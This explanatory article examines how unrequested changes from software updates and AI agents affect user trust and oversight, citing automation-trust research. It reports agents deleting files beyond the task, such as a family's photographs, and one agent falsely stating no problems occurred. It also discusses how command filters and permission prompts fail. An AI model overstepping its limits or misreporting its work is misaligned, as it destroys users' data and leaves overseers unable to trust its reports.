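# How unrequested automated changes affect user trust and the oversight of AI agents

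## What an unrequested change is, in software updates and in AI agents

An unrequested change is a change to a person's system, files or settings that the person did not ask for or specifically approve. Most people encounter such changes through automatic software updates, which replace parts of an operating system or program in the background. A newer source is AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages and taking other actions. Someone who has lost an afternoon's work to an update may block the next one, which may fix a flaw that attackers already use. If an agent causes the loss of files, the user has to decide how closely to watch it and whether to keep using it.

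In November 2024 an employee of a small British business wrote on Reddit that machines running Windows Server 2022 had upgraded themselves to Windows Server 2025, or were about to. The business was not ready for the new version and did not have the licences for it, according to ITPro's *Microsoft admits users received unexpected upgrades to Windows Server 2025*. Heise online's *Microsoft* reports that the company confirmed the upgrades but blamed other firms' software for some of them. Tom's Hardware's *Buggy Windows Update starts automatically 'upgrading' Windows 2022 servers* reports that an employee of Heimdal, one of those firms, blamed Microsoft for labelling the upgrade as both optional and a security update. If so, a tool that installs security fixes without asking would have installed the new operating system as if it were a security fix.

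The agent case dates from 7 February 2026. The investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to organise the desktop of his wife's computer, and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, it deleted some 15 years of family photographs with a terminal command that bypasses the Trash. The agent then wrote that its script had mistakenly run the delete command on what should have been a separate, empty folder. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* adds that Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that restores an earlier backup, and that he got the photographs back. The story rests on Davidov's own posts, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records the deletion as alleged.

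Davidov wanted a tidier desktop, and administrators who let software install security fixes want the fixes, but they had not approved the particular changes they got. This is why the definition depends on whether they approved the specific change. Clicking "Install" may not count as such approval. For *Betrayed By Updates* (2014), Vaniea, Rader and Wash interviewed 37 Windows users, some of whom had installed version 11 of Apple's media player iTunes without knowing that Apple had removed its navigation sidebar. One of them remembered thinking, "Where did my things go?"

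### Trust, reliance and what people switch off

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will serve their goals when they cannot check everything it does. Reliance is what the person does with the system, such as using, checking or overriding it. A person can rely on a system without trusting it. For example, someone who distrusts Windows updates may still receive every one because the default setting installs them and they never found how to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. It describes users who know the risk but still let an agent act without asking, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of questions in a session. Their settings alone would make them appear to trust the agent.

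People can rely on automation too little or too much. Disuse means turning off or ignoring automation that would have helped, as when someone disables updates after a bad one and misses later security fixes. Misuse means relying on automation more than its performance warrants, as when someone approves an agent's commands without reading them.

A user who is fed up with an automated system can turn off the automation, so that it does less, or turn off the checks on it, so that it does as much as before with less supervision. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the user seems to reject the defaults. After the loss, Davidov advised keeping Cowork out of one's real file system, which restricts the automation. In a report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding tool Cursor instead removed a check, disabling delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate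 files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Automatic software updates are themselves a protection, so a person who turns off Windows Update loses fixes. An AI agent's protections are mostly the checks around it, so a person who stops using the agent loses its help but is usually no less safe.

Some users bypass the settings with a workaround, which is a step taken outside the intended controls to avoid a change or a check. For example, a user might keep a PC off the internet so that it can't download updates. The PC then keeps its familiar programs, along with any flaws the updates would have fixed.

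### How an update reaches a computer

Windows is the example here because so many of the studies concern it. Microsoft's *Windows client updates, channels, and tools* divides an update into four phases. The PC first scans for updates by contacting a server at random intervals to check what is new and whether it suits the machine. It then downloads the files and installs them. Finally, it commits the change, usually by restarting, and until then it keeps running the old version. The user sees neither the scan nor the download. According to Microsoft's *How Windows Update works*, the component in charge runs silently to avoid disturbing the user. As a result, many people first learn of an update when they are asked to restart. By then the new files are in place, and the main thing left to decide is when to restart.

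A security update repairs a flaw that attackers could use, while a feature update adds, removes or rearranges functions. On Windows the two are only partly separate. Besides a yearly feature update, Microsoft issues "quality updates", typically on the second Tuesday of each month, which mix security fixes with other repairs and can include new drivers. A driver is software that lets the operating system work with a device or run code at its lowest level, so a faulty one can stop the whole machine. The monthly packages also bring new functions. Windows Central's *Windows 11's latest update will let you pause updates indefinitely* (2026) lists automatic restore points, a quieter Widgets panel and a new default method of installing printers in the July 2026 package, alongside the usual security and bug fixes. The package also changed the supplier of animated GIFs in the emoji panel because Google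 was retiring the service behind them, so anyone who declined that month's security fixes would have lost the GIFs too.

Vendors bundle changes this way partly because separate packages can each require a restart. In June 2026 Microsoft was testing a scheme that combines updates to drivers, firmware and the .NET software framework so that a PC restarts only once a month (Endicott, 2026, *Windows 11 is finally fixing its most annoying update problem*). Bundling also leaves the vendor fewer combinations of installed and missing fixes to test. However, users who want only the repair have to accept the other changes too.

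Updates can also bundle changes over time, though the word "cumulative" can be confusing because it has more than one meaning. Microsoft calls its quality updates cumulative because the latest one contains all the earlier fixes for that version of Windows. A PC that is three months behind needs only one package to catch up, but its owner cannot leave out the one change that breaks a printer. Vaniea and colleagues call updates "technically cumulative" when each one requires all the earlier ones, so a user who skipped an unwelcome redesign must accept it before installing a later security fix. In both cases, a user who keeps refusing one change must also refuse everything after it. Vaniea and colleagues also found that people who decline an update to a program often avoid later updates to it, even when the updates have no technical connection, and they call such updates "user cumulative".

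*Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) traces how Windows updates went from manual to automatic. Owners of Windows 95 had to visit a website to find out whether updates existed. Windows 98 came with a tool that checked for critical updates and announced them, but the user still had to download and install them. Windows ME, in 2000, could download updates by itself and install them if the user wished. Service Pack 2 for Windows XP made automatic installation the default, and the share of fully updated PCs then rose steeply. Windows Vista extended automatic installation from "important" updates to "recommended" ones.

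By Windows 7, the default routine gave users some control over the timing of updates. The PC downloaded an update, scheduled it for 3 a.m. the next day and showed a brief notice. The user could install it sooner. Otherwise installation began at 3 a.m., or when the machine was next turned on. If the update needed a restart, a ten-minute countdown appeared, which the user could postpone by ten minutes, an hour or four hours but could not dismiss. Users could also change the setting so that Windows only downloaded updates, only announced them, or did nothing until asked. Wash and colleagues regard this as a compromise that Microsoft could hardly avoid. Users have legitimate reasons to want a say, because an update may introduce a bug or remove a function they depend on, and a restart interrupts their work.

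Windows 10 took away most of home users' say over updates in 2015. A forced update is an automatic update that the ordinary user cannot refuse, or can only postpone for a limited time. That still roughly describes updates on home PCs, where, according to Microsoft's help pages, users can pause updates temporarily and choose a restart time. The definition fits less clearly since the July 2026 update, which lets users pause updates for up to 35 days and renew the pause by hand, apparently without end. If they forget to renew it, they will get the updates. AI products can change in much the same way when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot that people use every day.

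### How an agent works, and where a user can step in

An agent of the kind that deleted Davidov's photographs has two main parts. A language model produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. In the cycle Zhong and colleagues describe, the user types a request and the harness passes it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a structured instruction to, for example, read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which issues the next one. A task may take hundreds of these rounds. An agent on the user's machine generally runs with the user's privileges, so it can delete anything the user can.

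Oversight can begin before the agent acts. The user can limit it to certain folders, ask for a plan, or write down rules. Anthropic's guide to organising files with Cowork, for example, suggests stating what to keep, what to archive and what to delete. Harnesses add other rules, some of which screen commands by their wording. But models sometimes fail to follow written instructions, and a filter that blocks the standard delete command, rm, does not stop a line of Python that does the same thing.

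During the work, the user can watch the progress messages and interrupt. The harness can also show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the next action before it happens. But the prompt displays a command, which may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "cargo build", a routine instruction to compile a program. If the project contains a malicious component, approving the command lets that component read the user's login keys and alter the machine's configuration. Frequent prompts also lead to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention and eventually approve everything blindly or choose auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking about each action. Programmers call this setting "YOLO mode", from "you only live once". Anthropic's help page for Cowork describes actions that create, change or delete things as inherently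 riskier than reading, and recommends human oversight when the stakes are high.

Afterwards the user can read a summary, review the changes and undo the bad ones if that is still possible. Version-control systems such as Git, which keep a history of a project's code, miss files outside the project, and the agent can delete that history. Some acts can never be undone, such as letting an attacker read a password. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them and asks beforehand only about access it could not reverse, such as reading a secret. Davidov had no such system. The agent exceeded a limit he had set in advance, and a backup feature unrelated to the agent saved the photographs.

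### How agents differ from updates

A vendor initiates a software update, but a user initiates an agent's work, so the agent's unrequested changes are those that go beyond the user's request. Overreach is any action an agent takes outside its assigned task, whether or not its permissions allowed it. The definition doesn't depend on permissions because they are usually much broader than the task. For example, an agent that may delete one file in a folder can usually delete them all. Defining overreach by the task also leaves the boundary open to interpretation. "Organise the desktop" plainly excludes destroying the photographs, but whether it includes renaming them or deleting empty files depends on what the user had in mind. Because the user made the request, they may also feel partly to blame for overreach, which is unlikely after an update forces a restart.

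Faults in updates also tend to recur more predictably than agents' mistakes. A vendor sends the same package to many machines, so a fault tends to recur on similar ones, and people can warn each other. Some of the users whom Vaniea and colleagues interviewed had learned to check blogs and forums before installing anything, and Microsoft advises organisations to try updates on a small pilot group first. An agent's model generates new commands each time, so the same request may go well one day and badly the next, and the mistakes have little in common beyond their results. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues examined, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" erased the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. In another case, described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, a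 user asked for a backup and lost a whole profile folder, apparently because the agent confused two ways of writing a Windows path. A forum warning about one of these mistakes would not have helped the other user, and a run of successes is weaker evidence about an agent's next run than it would be for finished software.

Agents also make changes faster than software updates do. Windows makes big changes to itself about once a month and gives notice of the restart, while an agent may carry out hundreds of file operations and commands in one session. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported that an agent rebuilding a test environment followed links out of the test folders into the live ones and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. The countdown that Windows 7 gave before a restart was at least five times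 as long.

Unlike an update, which has only its release notes, an agent can also describe what it has done. This can help with oversight, as it did for Davidov, who learned from the agent's message which folder was gone. But the model generates the description the same way it generates the commands, and the description can be just as wrong. In another report in the study by Zhong and colleagues, an agent erased a file and then stated that no problems had occurred.

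## What theories of trust in automation predict after a bad change

Most theories about how people react to faulty automation come from cockpits, control rooms and factories, where an operator works beside a machine that can take over part of the job. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley define four terms. Use is when an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off, misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is relying on it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

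Abuse tends to leave people with whatever jobs the machine can't do. A home user who can only choose when to restart for an update has such a job, as does someone asked to approve an agent's hundredth command of the day. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which reviews these terms for research on AI chatbots, describes abuse as deploying automation beyond what users can effectively monitor or manage. Deploying an agent that carries out hundreds of file operations in a session could easily fit that description.

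Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that one agent command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a filter flags 99% of dangerous commands and 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 commands, it would flag about 50 safe ones and one dangerous one. A user who ignored every warning would be right about 98% of the time.

A train accident shows what can happen when someone silences a warning altogether. On 4 January 1987, three coupled freight locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of a passenger train traveling at more than 120 miles an hour. The collision killed the passenger train's engineer and 15 passengers, and injured 174 people. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988), the freight locomotives had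 a whistle that sounded in the cab if the engineer failed to acknowledge a more restrictive signal. Someone had wrapped its opening tightly in duct tape, so nobody could have heard it over an idling engine.

Investigators never established who taped the whistle or when. They identified the probable cause as the freight engineer's impairment from marijuana, together with the lack of automatic backup devices, and listed the muted whistle as a contributing factor. The NTSB noted that the shrill sound could be irritating, which is a plausible but unproven motive for muting it. More than one crew probably taped whistles, since federal inspectors reportedly found six to eight more taped whistles on the same company's locomotives.

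The whistle was a check on the people driving the train, so taping it is closer to turning off an agent's permission prompts than to turning off Windows Update. The tape also endangered people who may not have known about it. The NTSB thought that the engineer, if unaware of the tape, may have been relying on the whistle to announce any change of signal. The same report describes a 1979 collision in Wyoming. A brakeman had muted a whistle with a rag, and a later crew ran past a signal and hit another train, killing two people. The brakeman's disuse of the whistle led to misuse by the later crew, who couldn't tell by ear whether the whistle was muted or the track was clear.

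### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), note that trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

Researchers often fail to distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies have measured both by how often a user follows an AI's predictions. But a person's stated belief about an AI can change while their reliance stays the same, which *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) treats as a separate kind of failure.

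Lee and See, drawing on earlier work by John Lee and Neville Moray, describe trust as resting on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether that fits what the user wants. Automation has no motives of its own, but people can judge those of its designers.

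The unwanted upgrades to Windows Server 2025 could damage all three. Installing an operating system that a business is not ready to run is a failure of performance. If the upgrade was labelled as a security fix, administrators could no longer rely on the process that separates security fixes from upgrades. And because the new version needed new licences, an administrator might well wonder whether the purpose was to sell them, a suspicion that can reduce trust even if it is wrong.

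People also infer one basis of trust from another. When they see a fault, they guess at the mechanism behind it, and then at the intention. Lee and See cite research on managers which found that a mismatch between stated intentions and actions was particularly harmful to trust. A vendor risks the same harm if it presents automatic updates as protection and then uses them to deliver a redesign.

An agent's overreach probably damages trust differently from an unwelcome update. When Claude Cowork deleted the Davidov family's photographs, its performance was terrible, and its process included a command that bypassed the Trash. But nobody stood to gain from the deletion, so there was less reason to doubt its purpose. If that is typical, overreach should mostly make users doubt an agent's competence, while unwelcome updates should also make them doubt the vendor's motives. Making the product more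 reliable would do more to ease doubts about competence than doubts about motives.

Repairing one basis of trust doesn't repair the others. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cars, warns that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore acceptance before the driving improves. Similarly, an agent's clear and apologetic account of a deletion could restore the user's trust without making the next command safer.

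### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) leads to disuse. A loss of trust after a bad change therefore sometimes improves calibration, and blocking an update that would have crashed the PC doesn't count as disuse.

Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Trust has poor resolution if a person trusts an agent that fails once in ten tasks almost as much as one that fails once in 1,000. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of a system at the right time. A user with high functional specificity might distrust new drivers and still welcome security fixes. A user with high temporal specificity would reconsider their trust in an agent when its maker replaced the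 model behind it.

Bundling makes it hard for users to act on specific trust. A Windows user may judge correctly that drivers are the risky part and security fixes are worth having, but when both come in one package, even perfectly calibrated trust won't produce the right amount of reliance on each. Teaching the user about security wouldn't solve this.

### Trust against self-confidence

On Lee and Moray's account, two people can lose the same amount of trust and respond in opposite ways, because operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job by hand. They lean towards manual control when their self-confidence is higher and towards the automatic controller when their trust is higher. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this comparison the classic view of delegation in research on human-computer interaction.

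Users of a coding agent can compare their trust in it fairly directly with their confidence in doing the work themselves. After a bad edit, a professional programmer can go back to writing the code. Someone who has never programmed may trust the agent just as little but keep using it, because the alternative is to have no program. The comparison is less direct for software updates, since almost nobody writes their own security patches. What matters there is how confident users are that they can pick out the safe updates or stay out of trouble without them.

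That confidence may be misplaced. Lee and See describe a comparison in which students had more self-confidence than pilots and handed fewer tasks to the automation. A user who has removed one faulty update could likewise feel ready to manage all updates, although judging which security flaws attackers will use takes different skills.

The account doesn't explain how closely people oversee automation they keep using. Lee and Moray's operators chose between manual and automatic control of a plant, but an agent's user can also keep the agent and change how closely to watch it. Self-confidence could lead the user to watch more closely or less. A programmer who feels sure of spotting a bad command may read every prompt, or may choose auto-approve because any damage looks easy to repair.

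### Ironies, surprises and reactance

Some theories predict trouble when trust is high, or when the automation has done nothing wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic source for the first prediction, argues that designers automate tasks to remove human error but can build in errors of their own, and that they leave people to handle whatever they could not automate. As *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises the argument, operators lose skills through lack of practice and become passive monitors, a role people perform poorly.

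The better an agent usually works, the less prepared its user may be when it fails. A person who has approved 500 harmless commands has had little reason to study the next one. After a year of letting the agent write the code, the same person may also be worse at repairing it. Users who notice this loss of skill become less confident in themselves. Under Lee and Moray's comparison of trust and self-confidence, they may then keep relying on the agent after a serious failure, even though they trust it less, because they have no good alternative.

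In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings used the term "automation surprise" for moments when automation does something its operators did not expect. Their main examples came from airliners, whose flight computers can change mode without a new command from the pilots and with little indication that the mode has changed. Operators are surprised because they do not fully understand how the system works and get too little feedback about what it is doing. An iTunes user who cannot find the sidebar after an update is in a similar position, even though the new version works as Apple intended.

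Lee and See likewise note that a gap between expectation and behaviour can undermine trust even when automation performs well. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, since people can learn to work around a constant error. This suggests that agents' mistakes may be especially damaging to trust, because they vary from one run to the next.

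According to the theory of psychological reactance, which Jack Brehm introduced in a 1966 book, people feel an urge to get back a freedom they believe is theirs if someone threatens or removes it. The option they have lost also becomes more attractive, and the urge grows with the importance of the freedom. A user might therefore insist on the right to refuse an update that they would happily have installed if asked.

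Reactance depends partly on whether people believed they were free to choose, so it should be stronger in home users who lost their say over updates when they moved from Windows 7 to Windows 10 than in people whose devices have always updated automatically. An agent that crosses an explicit limit could also provoke reactance, because the user had already made the decision that the agent overrode.

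### Where the predictions part

If trust depended only on performance, a forced update that works perfectly and changes nothing visible should leave trust steady or raise it slightly. The user also has no reason for surprise. Reactance theory still predicts resentment if the user learns about the update and expected to have a say. If the user chooses to install an update and it breaks the sound, trust in its performance should fall, but there should be little reactance because nobody has taken away a freedom.

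The theories also interpret a long run without faults differently. On the calibration account, a user who has seen 500 correct actions has some reason to relax, whereas on Bainbridge's account the same record makes that user a worse supervisor. Both can be right, because a user's trust can match an agent's average reliability while the user is too inattentive to catch the occasional fault.

The theories also recommend different remedies, some of which conflict. If the problem is lost performance, the vendor should ship fewer faults. If it is surprise, the vendor should give better notice of what has changed, and if it is reactance, the vendor should give users a real option to refuse. A permission prompt before every action provides both notice and choice, but by Bainbridge's reasoning it also gives users a monitoring task that they will soon stop doing. Forcing people to accept a better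 product should restore their trust in its performance but could deepen their resentment.

The theories also differ on what people will switch off. Distrust should lead people to turn off the automation, especially if they are confident they can do without it. Overtrust or weariness with false alarms should lead them to turn off the checks. Reactance could lead them to turn off either one, depending on which they feel is imposed on them.

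### The hot stove effect

None of this explains why one bad experience should have a lasting effect if later versions are better. Lee and Moray found that the effect of a temporary fault on trust decays exponentially. If the fault first lowers trust by D, the shortfall after time t is roughly D × e^(−t/τ), where the constant τ sets how quickly trust adjusts. On this curve, trust eventually returns to its earlier level.

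But trust can recover only if the person sees the automation working. Lee and See describe a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and have no reason to trust it more. The loop is hardest to break when the automation carries out actions. An operator can watch a system that highlights targets without relying on it, but can't see how well an automatic pump controller works while running the pump by hand. Similarly, a user who blocks an update can't see how well it works. But an agent's user can judge some of its work before accepting anything, by asking for a plan or inspecting changes in a staging area such as the one Zhong and colleagues built.

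Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the general problem the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark, recounted in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot one, or on a cold one either. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they find out when they have overrated an option because they try it again, but they stay away from an option they have underrated and don't discover the mistake. This biases them against risky and novel options even if they don't dislike risk or novelty.

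The bias can also arise when people try something less often without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who tries something whose true average payoff is zero. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. If the first two tries average +1, the ten new results dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new result dilutes them much less, and the expected final average is −2/3, or about −0.67. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the mean final estimate across all learners is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. By the same logic, a user who delays updates after a bad one, and so sees fewer of them, will tend to keep too low an opinion of updates.

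Careful reasoning helps only partly. Denrell shows that learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability, are unbiased on average, but that under standard assumptions most of them still underestimate the option, while a minority with high estimates balance them out.

Forcing people to keep sampling would break the loop. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) cites a study of the London Underground by Larcom, Rauch and Willems, who found that some commuters kept using new routes that a strike had forced them to try. A forced update works the same way, since users see the good results whether they want to or not. However, Denrell and March point out that whatever stops people from rejecting good options too early also makes them persist longer with bad ones.

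### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A user's belief about how often updates do harm follows a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which is equivalent to having seen 20 updates, one of them harmful. The user therefore estimates the chance of harm at 1/20, or 5%. Each update brings 1 unit of benefit, and a harmful one also does 15 units of damage. Accepting an update is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 1/15, or about 6.7%, because the expected damage is then less than the benefit. The user's estimate is below that threshold, so the user accepts.

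When an update then does harm, the belief becomes Beta(2, 19), the estimate rises to 9.5%, and the user blocks further updates. Each harmless update after that would add one to the second number and lower the estimate slightly, as the table shows.

| Experience so far | Estimated chance of harm | If harm costs 15 | If harm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting belief | 1/20 = 5.0% | Accept | Accept |
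| One harmful update | 2/21 = 9.5% | Block | Accept |
| One harmful, then nine harmless | 2/30 = 6.7% | Exactly at the threshold | Accept |
| One harmful, then ten harmless | 2/31 = 6.5% | Accept | Accept |

The estimate would fall back below 6.7% only after ten harmless updates. At one package a month, that would take ten months, and a user who blocks updates sees none of the good results. That user's estimate stays at 9.5% indefinitely, even if the true figure is 5% and accepting updates would have been the better choice.

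An undo function can keep a user accepting updates without making the updates any more reliable. If it reduces the harm from a bad update from 15 to 10, the threshold for blocking rises to 10%, so a user who puts the risk at 9.5% continues to accept updates. Suppose that the true risk is 5% and all users start with the same belief. Without the undo function, one harmful update among the first nine is enough to make a user block updates, and about 37% of users will get at least one. With it, it takes two harmful updates among the first nine to make a user block, and about 7% of users will get that many.

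The result depends heavily on how much experience the first estimate is based on. A user with a Beta(10, 190) belief also expects harm 5% of the time, but that estimate is based on the equivalent of 200 updates. One bad update raises it only to 5.5%, and the user continues as before.

The model also assumes that a user who blocks updates hears nothing more about them. Real users read forums and talk to colleagues, and Lee and See note that reputation and gossip affect trust without direct contact. Such reports could persuade the user to accept updates again, or persuade someone who has never had a bad update to block them. A more farsighted user might accept one more update just to learn from it, but the model's user never does, because they consider only the next outcome.

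The value of an update also isn't constant. As a PC falls further behind, the next cumulative package repairs more flaws. In the example, the user should start accepting updates again once a package is worth more than about 1.43, even if the estimate stays at 9.5%. People probably don't notice this increase in value, because the benefit of a security fix is usually an attack that doesn't happen. The costs vary too, from a missing sidebar to a lost folder, and some harm can't be undone. The calculation also leaves out resentment and suspicion of the vendor's motives.

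For agents, the largest omission is that a real user can do more than accept or block. They can also accept with more or fewer checks, and the hot stove effect could apply to the checks as well. Someone who finds 50 prompts in a row pointless may turn them off, and will never see the prompt that would have let them stop a bad deletion. Unlike the user who blocks updates, this person will probably get evidence that the decision was wrong, but only after the agent has deleted something.

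## Laboratory experiments on how people rely on automation after it errs

The finding that trust recovers exponentially after a fault comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators could control it by hand or leave parts of it to automatic controllers. Lee and Moray followed the operators' trust through a series of faults and used time series analysis to derive a "trust transfer function", an equation that predicts trust from its causes. In simplified form, it is

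T(t) = φ × T(t − 1) + a × P(t) − b × F(t)

where T(t) is trust on run t, P(t) is how well the plant performed and F(t) is the size of any fault. The constants a and b set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the previous run's trust that carries over. This carry-over is what makes recovery gradual. If φ were 0.6, for example, 60% of the drop from a single fault would remain one run later, 36% after two runs and 13% after four.

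The operators' behaviour was more lopsided than the equation suggests. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators took over when a fault made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic control, and the rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

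The two situations are not fully comparable, since operators have little choice but to take over from a controller that no longer works. But the second result is hard to explain if people weigh their trust in the automation against their self-confidence, because failing by hand should have lowered the operators' self-confidence and made them more likely to use the automatic controllers. If home users behave similarly, someone who has turned off updates may leave them off even after a virus infects the PC.

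### Seeing the machine err

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students at Cameron University judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions of it. Telling them why the aid might err increased their trust and reliance even when this was unwarranted, so an explanation can lead people to rely too much on an aid they would otherwise underuse.

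*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and forecast how well applicants to a business school would do. They chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Those who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it, although it would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts.

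The same thing happened when people ranked US states by departing airline passengers, a task in which human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. That study had 410 participants, and a replication had 1,036. The result was also the same when 354 people chose between the model and someone else's forecasts. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and the human perform. The model did better for 83% of them, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The evidence is weaker for people who saw the model outperform the human, because the difference for them was statistically significant in the airline replication but not in the smaller original study.

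The participants also judged the model's errors more harshly than the human's. Watching the model err lowered their confidence in it in all four studies that varied what people saw, but watching the human err lowered their confidence in the human in only one. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human.

In the admissions task, participants watched a model miss by about 23 percentiles on average, which is ordinary inaccuracy in a hard forecasting problem. None of these participants had suffered anything like a lost folder. The aversion may not be specific to machines. In some later experiments, people who saw another person make a blatant mistake avoided that person much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same mistake. Deleting the wrong files is a very blatant mistake, so a user might react just as strongly to a human assistant who did it as to an agent.

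### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that a small amount of control removes much of this reluctance. They asked people to forecast students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. People could use the model's forecasts or their own, and some could also alter the model's forecasts within limits. The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816.

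| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Letting people adjust a forecast by up to two percentiles worked about as well as letting them adjust it by up to ten. People didn't use all of this leeway. On average, those allowed ten percentiles moved a forecast by five, and those allowed two moved it by 1.33. In a third study, 818 people made a round of forecasts and then learned how they had done. Those who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round.

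This fits reactance theory, since people seem to want some say in the result, however small. It also suggests easy ways to make updates more acceptable, such as letting users decline one component or choose the installation order. However, no participant in these studies had a forecast forced on them after years of being free to refuse it, so the effect could be smaller among people who already resent a vendor.

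The participants also did better with the model because it outperformed them. Giving people slight control over a system that performs worse than they do should also make them use it more, which would be misuse.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) reports an experiment that measured people's sense of control over a computer-using agent separately from their use of that control. Its 37 participants supervised the agent as it worked across several applications, once through a chat window and once through a console that let them edit the state of the task, stop the agent and roll its work back to a checkpoint. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.54 with the console and 4.36 with the chat window. Participants also felt more able to stop and redirect the agent with the console, and they used rollback 17 times with it, compared with four times with the chat window.

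But with each interface, only 12 of the 35 corrections that participants made at a scripted moment succeeded. Trust was therefore more than a point higher with the console even though people's corrections worked no more often. The console might still help with a live agent, because the agent's steps in this experiment were a recording, identical in both conditions. The extra trust was also not simply false security, since the gap between how sure people were of their understanding and how often they were right was 13 percentage points with the console and 26 with the chat window. Each of those figures rests on only about 20 answers.

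### False alarms and misses

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. False alarms should make people slower to act on the next warning. Misses should make people stop treating silence as a sign of safety and check more themselves.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 undergraduates perform a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults with the help of an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made people less willing to act on warnings and less willing to assume that all was well when there was no warning, while misses appeared to weaken only that assumption. The timing of errors probably matters too, but Sanchez noted in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that researchers had focused on how often automation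 errs and almost completely ignored how its errors are spread over time.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues found no evidence that frequent false alerts made US air traffic controllers ignore true ones or react to them more slowly, although the preceding results would suggest such a cry-wolf effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009) used records of 495 alerts that had warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Control centres with more false alerts did have more alerts that got no response. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

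The controllers had a radar display and years of training, so they could judge for themselves whether two aircraft were converging. The undergraduates were busy with another task and depended more on the aid. False alarms may therefore do the most harm when warnings are hard to check. Permission prompts are hard to check and usually concern harmless actions, so they may be prone to this problem.

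### Preferring the machine's advice

People do not start out averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people generally followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates about an image and forecasting songs' popularity. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

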